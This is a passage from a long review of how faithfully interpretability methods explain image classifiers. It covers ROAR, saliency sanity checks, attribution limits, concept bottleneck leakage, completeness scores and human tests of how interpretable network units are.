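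The researchers' experiment on artificial data shows the difference. Only four of the 16 measurements in the data carried information about the label, and the researchers removed the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they started removing the informative four. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly made the 12 useless measurements look important. However, all 16 measurements shared the same random disturbance, and the formula for the data implies that the original model used the 12 to cancel it, much as noise-cancelling headphones use a microphone that picks up the surrounding noise, so the model did depend on them. ROAR is better at showing which inputs are informative, while deletion is closer to showing which inputs a particular model uses, if one can avoid the strange images.

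*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that ROAR also favours blurry maps. Blurring a map cannot add information about the classifier, because the blur filter uses only the map, yet it improved the map's score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because, with a blurred map, ROAR tends to remove whole areas of an image, whereas a network can make up for single missing pixels from their similar neighbours. On photographs of birds, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same total size left it with 28%, although neither choice depended on the classifier. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had similarly reported that smoothing its own maps raised their ROAR scores to the level of smoother rivals. This bias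 is a problem for superhuman classifiers, because a correct map of a very fine pattern would probably score worse than a vague blob over the whole bird.

Maps derived from people rather than the model can also score well. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which maps of where people looked had higher fidelity to a network than four kinds of attribution map. They infer that the network's processing was close to human vision and that the attribution maps failed to capture it. Alternatively, such tests may give high scores to any map that finds the object.

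Müller's team cut out the parts of images that attribution methods highlighted, then had people and a ResNet classify them. The human and ResNet results mostly agreed on which methods produced recognisable pieces, but differed on pieces that people had selected. This test shows what people or a network can recognise from a fragment, but not whether the network relied on that fragment when it classified the whole image.

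### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the image the same and replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively until nothing it had learned was left. They compared the maps before and after. If a map barely changes when all the trained weights have been replaced, it can't explain what the network learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the team found this to be true of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that blocks negative signals. A map may look sensible simply because it traces the edges in the photograph.

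This test can rule a method out, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method's explanations are faithful. A program that converted the network's weights into a random-looking pattern of dots would pass, since new weights would produce new dots. Researchers still sometimes treat a pass as stronger evidence than it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, takes large changes in its maps after randomisation as a sign that they highlight what the model relies on.

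Failing the test may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, so the researchers knew which object each map should highlight. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test, so the earlier result depended partly on the images. But the right answer in the two-object test is always something people can recognise, and a method that passes might still fail to find a pattern nobody has a name for.

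### Misleading pictures and misleading sums

Feature visualization shares a weakness with the deletion test, because its synthetic images are also unlike anything the network normally receives. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues modified networks so that the visualizations could show almost anything, while the units responded to ordinary photographs much as before. This is possible because a network can process synthetic images and photographs differently. They found signs that unmodified networks do this too. If a unit's visualization shows black and gold bars, those bars may not be what activates the unit in a photograph of a goldfinch.

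Daniel Filan expressed a related doubt in his comments on evhub's post. When researchers put few restrictions on the search, the pictures don't look like anything, which suggested to him that nobody really knows what the units represent. If a superhuman classifier yields a strange picture, one can't tell by looking at it whether the unit responds to something people don't recognise or the search reached images where the unit's behaviour has no bearing on photographs.

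Attribution maps have limits that better engineering cannot remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for popular methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP. The scores these methods produce add up to the difference between the model's output for an image and its output for a reference image. For models as flexible as neural networks, using such scores to predict how the output reacts to small changes in the image can be no better than guessing.

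Suppose a goldfinch score depends only on the brightness of the wing bar. It is 0 for a black wing, rises to 5 at 90% brightness, and falls to 3 at full brightness. For a photograph with a fully bright wing bar, the method attributes 3 points to brightness, which is the correct difference from a black wing. Darkening the wing bar slightly would raise the score, but someone might conclude from the 3 points that it would lower it. Bilodeau's team recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on suitable variations of the image.

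### Building the explanation into the classifier

Researchers can also test directly whether a feature inside the network has an effect by turning it off or up and watching the output. But this too can put the network into a state it never normally reaches, so Madsen and colleagues recommend keeping each feature within the range it takes on real inputs. When one feature is off, another may take over, which makes the first look unimportant. A set of features can also pass such tests without reflecting what the network learned. Madsen's team cites work from 2026 in which random versions of sparse autoencoders did as well on editing tests as fully trained ones.

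To avoid having to recover features afterwards, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, made the explanation part of the classifier. They inserted a sparse autoencoder into a trained network, so that the later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. The directions in its dictionary, which they call concepts, are therefore what the rest of the network computes with. The team used a special type of layer that lets them write the score for any label as an exact sum:

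score = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + *w*₃*u*₃ + …

Here *u*ₖ is how strongly concept *k* is active in the image, and *w*ₖ is its weight for that label. In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" score. The researchers can trace each concept back to the pixels in the same way. With up to 16,384 concepts, the modified networks lost less than three percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet.

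This sum is complete, but its weights depend on which concepts are active. Suppose two concepts each have an activation of 1, and each one's weight is three times the other's activation. Each contributes 3 points to a total of 6. Switching one off also reduces the other's weight to zero, so the score falls by 6 rather than 3. An exact sum therefore doesn't guarantee that each contribution predicts the effect of removing its concept. This is a good reason to follow Jacovi and Goldberg, who say researchers should test "inherently interpretable" models as strictly as any other.

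Parchami-Araghi's team tested their method, FaCT, by removing concepts in order of contribution. Scores and accuracy fell faster than with other rankings of the same concepts. Part of the drop in the earlier layers came from a few concepts that were active in every image and probably represented an average. Removing these severely disrupts the network's output, but they can't explain why one photograph got the label "goldfinch" and another "siskin". FaCT's ranking still did better than the others when the researchers left those concepts in place.

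FaCT also shows that concepts can be part of the computation without matching the parts that people have labelled. In one dataset of labelled object parts, annotators had no category for a ship's mast or the white blaze on a dog's face, but FaCT had concepts for both. A test that required every concept to match a labelled part would have counted them as failures. People can easily see and name a mast, though, so these examples show only that the annotators' list was incomplete, not that the classifier used concepts people lack.

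Parchami-Araghi and colleagues showed 38 volunteers the ten photographs that most activated each concept, usually with the responsible pixels highlighted, and some concepts got low ratings for interpretability. The researchers accept that a faithful explanation may not be understandable, and they leave open whether a model without the low-rated concepts could be as accurate. They did not check whether those concepts matter most on images that people get wrong. Their networks also aren't among the few that have outperformed people on ImageNet, and an accuracy loss of three points could erase much of such a lead.

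*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It starts with a list of phrases for each class, such as "floppy ears", and uses another program to find what they describe in the images. It keeps the concepts that occur often and that together cover the object well. To measure how much a concept matters, it blanks out the concept's region and calculates the relative drop in the classifier's confidence. For example, if confidence in "goldfinch" falls from 90% to 60%, the concept gets a weight of one third.

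Everyone can understand explanations built from named concepts, but these explanations can never include a feature that has no name. Elisha's team suggests that concepts tied to human categories may also keep incidental background details out of explanations. If a classifier recognises goldfinches by the thistle in the background, a faithful explanation should include the thistle.

### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

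In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful to it. If one were, it would be equivalent to the black box, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, users can't know whether it is wrong in theirs. Rudin concludes that people should make important decisions with models that are interpretable from the start.

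Jacovi and Goldberg agree that explanations lose information and so must differ from the model on some inputs, but they don't think this makes explanations useless. Rudin's argument also confuses being incomplete with being false. "The gold wing bar raised the score by 3 points" may be true even if it leaves out a hundred other influences. And if someone did find a readable network that matched the original completely, as Goh hoped, the fact that nobody needed the original any more would not be an objection, because they could use the readable one.

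Philosophers have replied that science often explains things with falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. No such molecules exist, but the law explains why heating a sealed container of air raises the pressure inside. Will Fleisher argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that we should see explanations of black boxes as idealized models of this kind. On his view, a simple model can give us real understanding of a network even though the two work quite differently inside.

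Emily Sullivan agrees that an explanation can contain some falsehoods, but she argues in *SIDEs* (2024) that researchers have to show that a particular method's distortions are harmless for its purpose. She finds that leading attribution methods currently fall short of this standard. The gas law, which ignores the attraction between molecules, also illustrates her point. That attraction hardly matters for air at room temperature, but it makes gases condense when they get cold enough, so an explanation of condensation can't leave it out.

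An explanation of why a classifier outperforms people can contain some errors and still be faithful. It can round the weights, leave out influences too small to change a label, or treat a wing bar as present or absent when the network responds to many shades. It can describe 10,000 weak cues by their average, as long as that average gives the right answers. It can even be wrong about many of the 880 photographs that the person also gets right, though it would then be a poor guide to how the classifier handles ordinary goldfinches.

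A faithful explanation must account for whatever decides the 70 photographs that only the classifier gets right. A method that smooths away fine patterns or drops every unnamed feature could miss this. The most misleading error would be to replace the classifier's category with the nearest human one. If "gold wing bar" and the actual feature agree on ordinary photographs but differ on the hard ones, the familiar name will hide the difference that someone is trying to explain. It would be better to write "unnamed pattern, 4 points" and show examples, which is incomplete but true and gives the next researcher a place to start looking.

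## How much of a classifier's decision can human concepts account for?

An entry like "unnamed pattern, 4 points" keeps an explanation true, but people would learn little from an explanation made up mostly of such entries. Its usefulness therefore depends on how much of the classifier's decision named concepts can account for. To measure this, researchers first have to find the concepts inside the network.

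### Finding a concept inside a network

The most direct approach is to check whether a single unit is active where the concept appears in the image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels the concept covers. The team ran the images through a network and recorded where each unit was most active, keeping only the top 0.5% of its activations. They then scored every unit against every concept:

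score = (area where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these is true)

They counted a unit as a detector of a concept if it scored above 0.04 for that concept. This is a low threshold. If a unit's active regions and the labelled wheels each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 80 pixels is enough to make the unit a "wheel detector", although most of what it responds to is not a wheel. But a much higher threshold would be unfair because the team kept so little of each unit's activity. If a concept covers 5% of the images, even a unit that responds to nothing else can score only about 0.1.

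A unit that responds to a category missing from Broden gets either no name or the name of something that often appears in the same place. Bau's team acknowledged this, and their own test shows that it happens even when people have a word for the category. They took units that people had already described and asked raters whether each name fitted. In the last convolutional layer, names written by people fitted 91% of the units, and names from Broden fitted 71%. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%. Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures, so a low score in that layer reflects gaps in Broden more than the network itself.

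A concept may also be spread over several units. When Bau and colleagues randomly mixed the units of one layer, they found 80% fewer distinct detectors, although the mixed layer contained exactly the same information. Looking for directions instead of single units avoids this problem, as TCAV does in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. If *c* is the concept vector, the sensitivity of one photograph's goldfinch score to the concept is

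*S* = ∇*h* · *c*

where ∇*h* lists how fast the goldfinch score changes with each unit's activation. With only two units, ∇*h* might be (2, −1) and *c* might be (0.6, 0.8). Then *S* is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "gold wing bar" raises the score.

The TCAV score counts only how often *S* is positive, so a concept that raises the goldfinch score slightly in every photograph gets the maximum of 1. TCAV scores therefore do not measure what share of a decision a concept accounts for. Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector, so Kim's team recalculated each vector, typically 500 times, against different random images and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. This test shows that the vector has a consistent effect, but not that it represents the concept it is named after. When the team sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector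 for "CEO", pinstripes came first. TCAV also cannot find a category that nobody has collected examples of.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) does not use the list. Its method, ACE, takes about 50 photographs of one class and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to get whole objects as well as parts and textures. It enlarges every segment to full size, runs it through the network, and groups segments with similar activations. It then discards segments that fit poorly into their group and calculates a TCAV score for each group.

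ACE can find cues that people might not think of testing. In the basketball class, the most important group showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training photographs the researchers checked contained a jersey. People recognised the groups easily, picking out the segment that did not belong from a set of six 99% of the time. They agreed less on what to call a group. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym of it. Five concepts per class were enough to recover roughly 80% of the network's accuracy.

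ACE can group examples of a category that has no name, but only if they fit inside segments and occur often. This excludes a faint pattern across the whole photograph. ACE also deliberately discards rare segments, such as a patch of grass in a single photograph of a police van, so it would discard a cue that decides only a few difficult photographs.

Later methods mostly replace the grouping step. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) distinguishes methods that cluster activations from methods that rewrite them as sums of a few directions. Sparse autoencoders do this rewriting on a large scale. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) start from the network's own units. They trace one photograph's score back through the network to find the units that contributed most, then show other images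 in which those units mattered. For a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the most important unit seemed to respond to dots, and others to red spots and black eyes. The researchers named the units based on their own "subjective understanding" of the example images. Such methods can include a feature that has no name, but a person looking at the examples may still give it the nearest familiar name.

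### The completeness score

A list of important concepts may still leave out most of what the classifier uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure this. They take the activations of one layer and keep only the concept scores, which record how strongly each concept's direction is active in each part of the image. A small extra network, *g*, turns these scores back into a full set of activations, and the rest of the original classifier uses them to choose a label. The researchers train *g* to make those labels as accurate as possible, then calculate

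completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (classifier's accuracy − chance)

Suppose there are ten classes, the classifier is right 90% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 75% of the time. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so completeness is (75 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.81.

The missing 0.19 could come from a familiar concept that nobody put on the list, such as the thistle, or from a listed concept that the method measures badly, because the vector for "wing bar" misses some wing bars. The concept scores might also contain enough information to close the gap, but *g* failed to extract it. (*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proposes a measure that doesn't require learning *g*, partly because learning it takes time.) Only the part of the gap that these problems don't explain would be evidence of features for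 which people have no concept. Researchers could get closer to isolating that part by adding more concepts, measuring them better and enlarging *g* until the score stopped rising.

The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how many concepts are missing. Yeh and colleagues describe a classifier whose answer depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. If each concept appears in half of the images, independently of the others, someone who can check for all but one of them can only guess the classifier's answer. A list missing one concept therefore has a completeness of 0, and adding that concept raises it to 1.

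The team divides the completeness score among concepts that work together by averaging what each concept adds over every possible order of adding them. Suppose the red face alone gives a completeness of 0.50, the wing bar alone 0.30, and both together 0.81. The red face adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.51 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.505. The wing bar's share is 0.305, and the two shares add up to 0.81.

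A high score can also be misleading. The formula compares the predictions made from the concepts with the correct labels, not with the classifier's predictions, so it doesn't show whether both classify the same images correctly. Gabriel Goh's standard of equal accuracy has the same limitation. A large enough set of arbitrary directions would also score close to 1, since together they would contain nearly all the information in the layer. Yeh's team therefore also train their concepts to be recognisable, favouring directions whose closest image patches resemble each other and differ from those of other concepts. With 50 classes of animals, they obtained 53 concepts, including grass, which counted towards squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

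They also point out that the score can help diagnose a network. If a set of concepts scores as nearly complete but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain.

For a classifier that outperforms people, a completeness of 0.9 may mean very little. In the earlier example, the classifier was right on 95% of 1,000 photographs and the person on 90%. If there were ten classes, concepts that only reproduced the person's answers would score (90 − 10) / (95 − 10), or 0.94, but would miss all 70 photographs that only the classifier labelled correctly.

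### Forcing every decision through named concepts

One can measure the same gap by building a classifier that uses only named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, and *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which presents a recent variant, traces the idea to 2009 work on attributes. A concept bottleneck model first scores each concept on a fixed list, then chooses a label from those scores alone. If the list is inadequate for the task, the model should be less accurate than an ordinary network.

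Koh's team tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained the two steps in several ways. The last column puts their accuracies into the completeness formula, with the ordinary network as the reference:

| | Species errors | Share of accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 1 |
| Species step learns from the true attributes | 24.0% | 0.92 |
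| Species step learns from the model's attribute scores | 24.3% | 0.92 |
| Both steps learn together | 19.9% | 0.97 |

They also graded arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The bottleneck did not hurt performance, and two versions did slightly better than the ordinary network. But radiologists had assigned the correct grades from these same findings, so the findings should have been enough to predict the grades.

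Much of the loss on birds may come from errors in predicting the 112 attributes, rather than from having too few attributes. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote. If every species has its own combination, a model that got all the attributes right would never confuse two species. The model got 3.4% of them wrong, or about four per photograph.

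Deciding by vote also means that a species with a yellow belly counts as yellow-bellied even in a photograph taken from behind. The easiest way to get that attribute right is to recognise the species first and then infer its belly colour, which reverses the intended order. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) applied attribution methods to bottleneck models and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. The label may therefore depend entirely on a score called "yellow belly" even when that score is not based on the bird's belly.

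Some designs recover accuracy with a residual path, a group of unnamed units that bypass the concepts and feed straight into the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that restricting such a model to its named concepts can lower its accuracy substantially. That drop can overstate how much accuracy depends on information outside the concepts, because a model trained with a residual path may use it for information the concepts could have carried. For example, a bird classifier might score 82% with its residual path and 50% after someone switches the path off, while a model trained without one scores 76%. Named concepts alone can then support 76% accuracy, so only 6 of the 32 points lost require the residual path. The other 26 come from the first classifier's reliance on unnamed units where named concepts would have worked.

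### When "wing bar" means more than a wing bar

Even without the residual path, a bottleneck model's decision can depend on more than the concepts. The model usually outputs each concept as a number between 0 and 1. It might give a goldfinch 0.91 for "wing bar" and a siskin 0.93. Both scores indicate a wing bar, but the label step can learn to use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. A concept leaks information about the task if its score reveals more about the label than the concept's true presence or absence would. It can also leak information about other concepts.

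Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a striking example. Many recent bottlenecks calculate the concept scores as weighted sums of a network's activations *a*, and then calculate the label scores as weighted sums of the concept scores. Two such steps are equivalent to one:

*W*₂(*W*₁*a*) = *Wa*, where *W* = *W*₂*W*₁

With enough concepts, the model can therefore do anything an ordinary linear classifier can, regardless of what the concepts are called. When the team replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, or with terms from Roman law, a model of this kind still classified more than 85% of images correctly on 100 ImageNet classes.

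They inserted a step between the activations and the concept scores that turns negative numbers into zero, so that the two sums no longer merge. They trained the scores to match a separate text-and-image model's measure of similarity between the photograph and the concept's name. Using nonsense concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The design reached 85.5% with sensible concepts, so it must still have been right about 60% of the time with nonsense, compared with 1% for guessing. Random letters would score about 0.65 in the completeness formula. The text-and-image model presumably gives every photograph some degree of similarity to any string, and 2,500 such numbers contain a good deal of information about the photograph. Tapli and colleagues recommend comparing relevant and irrelevant concepts as a standard test, and accept that their own models need further checks for leakage.

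*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as accuracy beyond what the true concepts could support. Suppose two equally common species share every attribute on the list. Someone who knew only the attributes would name the right species half the time, so if a bottleneck does so 90% of the time, 40 points of its accuracy come from leakage. The measure can miss leakage that offsets mistakes. A model that loses ten points by mispredicting attributes and gains ten through leakage would appear to have none.

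Another measure, the leakage score, compares how much the predicted and the true concepts reveal about the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied it to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and a version that represents each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098. A third version scored only 0.002, because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the concepts affect the label.

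*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before the label step, so that 0.91 and 0.93 both become 1. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) says that rounded concepts leak more than unrounded ones, but this is hard to believe because rounding cannot add information to a score. Rounding can remove legitimate information, such as how gold the bar is, and the pattern of mistakes across many rounded scores might still identify a species.

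Training the label step on the true concepts also helps limit leakage, because the step can't learn what small differences in the model's concept scores mean. Koh's team did this in the version with a 24.0% error rate. The version that learned both steps together had an error rate 4.1 percentage points lower, but it could adjust its concepts to suit the task, so part of its accuracy may come from leakage.

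Leakage also makes bottleneck models harder to correct. A birder who sees that the model has misjudged the wing colour can correct that score, which should improve the label. In a leaky model, the correction may make the label worse because it removes hidden information that the label step relied on.

### How large is the gap in 2026?

Tapli and colleagues compared their bottleneck with an ordinary linear classifier that uses the same network's activations. Neither has a residual path. The column headings give the two text-and-image models that supplied the target scores for the concepts:

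| Network, task | Ordinary classifier | Bottleneck, SAIL | Bottleneck, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 100 ImageNet classes | 91.3% | 85.6% | 90.1% |
| Perception Encoder, 100 ImageNet classes | 96.6% | 93.6% | 96.1% |

With the same list of concepts, the ResNet's accuracy loss shrank from nearly six points to about one when a different model, SigLIP, scored the concepts. SigLIP may measure the named concepts better, in which case missing concepts didn't cause most of the original gap, or its scores may leak more information. The test with random strings used SAIL, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right. The gap was much larger on a harder task, recognising 365 kinds of scene, where the ResNet scored 47.3% without the bottleneck and 35.4% with it.

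GPT-3 generated the list from the class names, without access to the classifier. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, instead take concepts from the network they want to explain. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in the network's activations. For each direction, GPT-4.1 is given ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not, and proposes a name for the concept. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images for whether the concept is present, and the researchers train a new concept detector on those labels. They also limit how many concepts can contribute to a decision, which leaves less room for leakage. They report that their models are more accurate than earlier bottlenecks under the same limit, and that earlier bottlenecks are often much less accurate than ordinary networks after controlling for leakage.

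This approach should work well for familiar concepts that nobody thought of listing, such as the jersey, but it is less suited to features that only the network can detect. De Santis and colleagues retrain the detectors because a name is only a guess about what a direction responds to. But the final model then uses whatever GPT-4.1 recognises under that name, even if the original direction responded to something else. The team also removes rarely active directions as long as this lowers a measure of the network's performance by no more than about 1%. The best classifiers beat the best person on ImageNet by about one image in a hundred, so directions removed within that limit could include features that contribute to the lead.

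*Concepts from Representations* also starts from directions in a model, CLIP, but then uses a language model to score the candidate concepts. Concepts score highly only if they are easy to see, help to tell classes apart and are not shortcuts such as backgrounds. This makes sense for building a classifier that people can trust, but as an explanation of the original model it could, like ConEx, leave out a shortcut the model relied on, such as a thistle.

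### The same network with different labelled images

Any method that uses labelled concepts also depends on the images that carry the labels. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains one scene classifier twice, using two parts of Broden. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first part, but plaything and road with the second. Of 123 units named by network dissection, 60 got very different names from the two parts. One was named "pool table" with the first part and "horse" with the second.

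TCAV was no more stable. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, although each vector recognised its concept well in its own images. This is possible because a layer has many units, and many different boundaries can separate the same two groups. But the classifier may respond quite differently to a step along each vector, so the effect of the concept is not well defined until someone chooses the images. Ramaswamy's team recommend images similar to the classifier's training images.

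They also found that concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a measure of detection that runs up to 100%, the median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. The classifier's explanation for "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all harder to detect than the bathroom itself. A network that can recognise bathrooms more reliably than toilets probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by first finding the toilet.

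The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because the team took the class scores from a classifier trained to recognise those classes, but detected the concepts with a simple linear model on top of a general-purpose network. But using a scene classifier's activations made no significant difference. The network could also combine weak evidence for a toilet, a shower and a bathtub, and so identify a bathroom with more confidence than any of the three objects. The finding counts against explanations in which the network first recognises the concepts and then infers the class from them, but it doesn't show that the network makes no use of the concepts.

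### Can a complete explanation be short enough to use?

In the third part of their study, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 people explanations with different numbers of concepts. Each participant marked which concepts were present in a photograph. The computer added up the weights of those concepts for each of four possible scenes, and the participant had to say which scene the classifier had chosen.

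| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the image that people noticed | 72% | 61% | 57% | – |
| Prediction of the classifier's answer | 65% | 63% | 64% | 60% |
| Time per photograph | 17 s | 28 s | 46 s | 12 s |

The prediction row gives the accuracy people would have had by always choosing the scene with the highest total. The team had included only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the classifier's answer, so someone who marked every concept correctly and chose the highest total would have been right every time. The explanations were complete enough to predict the classifier's answers for these photographs, but people did hardly better with them than with a few example images.

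The researchers recommend using at most 32 concepts, based on the decline in how many concepts people noticed and on the number they said they preferred. Most chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The recommendation isn't a fixed human limit, and predictions were no worse with 32 concepts than with 8. Participants had to search for every concept themselves. If each concept's location were marked, they would only have to check it, and might cope with more.

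A classifier may need thousands of concepts in total but only a few for one decision. The networks that Parchami-Araghi's team modified had up to 16,384 concepts, most of them unrelated to goldfinches. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) look for a minimal sufficient set of concepts for the label of one image. They treat each unit in the network's second-to-last layer as a concept and require its activation to stay between 0 and 1. A set is sufficient if the label would stay the same however the other units changed within those limits, and minimal if removing any unit would make it insufficient.

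One can work out from their definitions when such a set will be short. Units can be omitted as long as, for each rival label, the amounts by which they could reduce the current label's lead add up to less than that lead. Suppose "goldfinch" leads its only rival, "siskin", by 6 points, and 30 minor concepts could each reduce that lead by 0.15. Together they could reduce it by only 4.5, so the explanation can omit all 30. If the lead is 0.6 points, the explanation can omit only three and must keep the other 27.

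Close decisions therefore need long explanations. When a classifier outperforms people, its decisions are probably close on some images and not on others. It may identify a komondor by a wide margin when a person has never heard of the breed, and two or three concepts could then be enough. If it outperforms people by adding up many weak cues, as in the earlier model with 10,000 of them, an explanation can leave out almost none.

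Hoarau and colleagues tested their method on images of cats, dogs and birds. An image can have several minimal sets, depending on the order in which the method tries to remove units, so two people could get different sufficient explanations of the same decision. Even a short set may be hard for people to interpret. The researchers chose not to require that their concepts mean anything to people because, they note, the units inside a network rarely match features people would recognise.

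## Are the features of better models harder for people to understand?

If the units inside a network rarely match features people would recognise, the units in more accurate networks might be clearer or even stranger. Chris Olah expected them to become clearer at some stages and stranger at others as accuracy improves. Evan Hubinger described this hypothesis in a 2019 post, and Olah replied that the description was accurate.

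### Olah's curve

Olah used a graph to show how easy models are to understand as they become more capable. The curve starts high, because anyone can read the coefficients of a simple model such as a linear regression. It then drops, Olah argued, because middling networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones instead. Such a network might use one feature for both wing bars and yellow leaves because it has no room for two. As networks improve further, up to about human performance, their concepts become crisper and easier to understand. Beyond that point, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become "quite alien".

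A feature can be crisp, meaning it responds to one definite thing, even if people have no concept for it. On this view, weak networks are hard to understand because their features aren't crisp, while superhuman networks are hard to understand because people lack concepts for what their features respond to.

In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah wrote that he expected alien concepts to be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them, but that they would "take more and more effort to understand". He had already had to learn many features for telling dog breeds apart. Hubinger suspected that the curve falls at the end only because it assumes an unaided person. With help from AI systems, he thought, interpretability might keep rising or at least level off.

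The post's evidence for the rising part of the curve is that Olah had found InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, thought this evidence was weak. He argued that the concepts of powerful classifiers may look close to ours, but that it is hard to be confident about that without knowing how the network computes them. The strange pictures from feature visualization added to his doubts.

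Filan also pointed out that a network's concepts could be easy to understand and still be hard to find. People understand their own concepts perfectly well, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring. Olah's team had by then worked out how parts of InceptionV1 operate, but they did it by inspecting neurons and weights by hand, and Filan did not expect that to work for much larger networks. He knew of nothing that Go players had learned from looking inside superhuman Go programs, although they had learned a lot from watching them play. (The chess concepts that researchers later extracted from AlphaZero are a counterexample from another game.)

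### Can people predict what activates a unit?

Olah's comparison relied on his own impression of the two networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) instead used a test with right answers. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate one unit of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it as little as possible. She then sees two new photographs and chooses the one she thinks also activates the unit strongly.

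Ten people took the main test. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as examples and 82% of the time with synthetic images made by feature visualization. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than laypeople. Participants did only slightly better on units that earlier researchers had picked as especially interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

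Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the test easy by using new photographs with the most extreme activations. Someone might correctly choose a goldfinch over a lorry without knowing whether the unit responds to the wing bar, the colour yellow or birds in general.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same test to compare nine networks. They had reasons to expect larger ones to do better. Networks trained on more data make errors more like people's, which might mean they use features more familiar to people. A larger network also has more units, so it might not need to pack several features into one unit. This is close to Olah's explanation for the rising part of his curve.

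The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a version of ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The team tested 84 random units from each network, and about 30 people judged each unit. When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, made no difference to these scores, but scores with synthetic images fell as accuracy rose.

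The 80% score also depended on using extreme photographs. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the top. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic images they fell almost to chance. People may therefore recognise what activates a unit most but know little about how it responds to an ordinary photograph.

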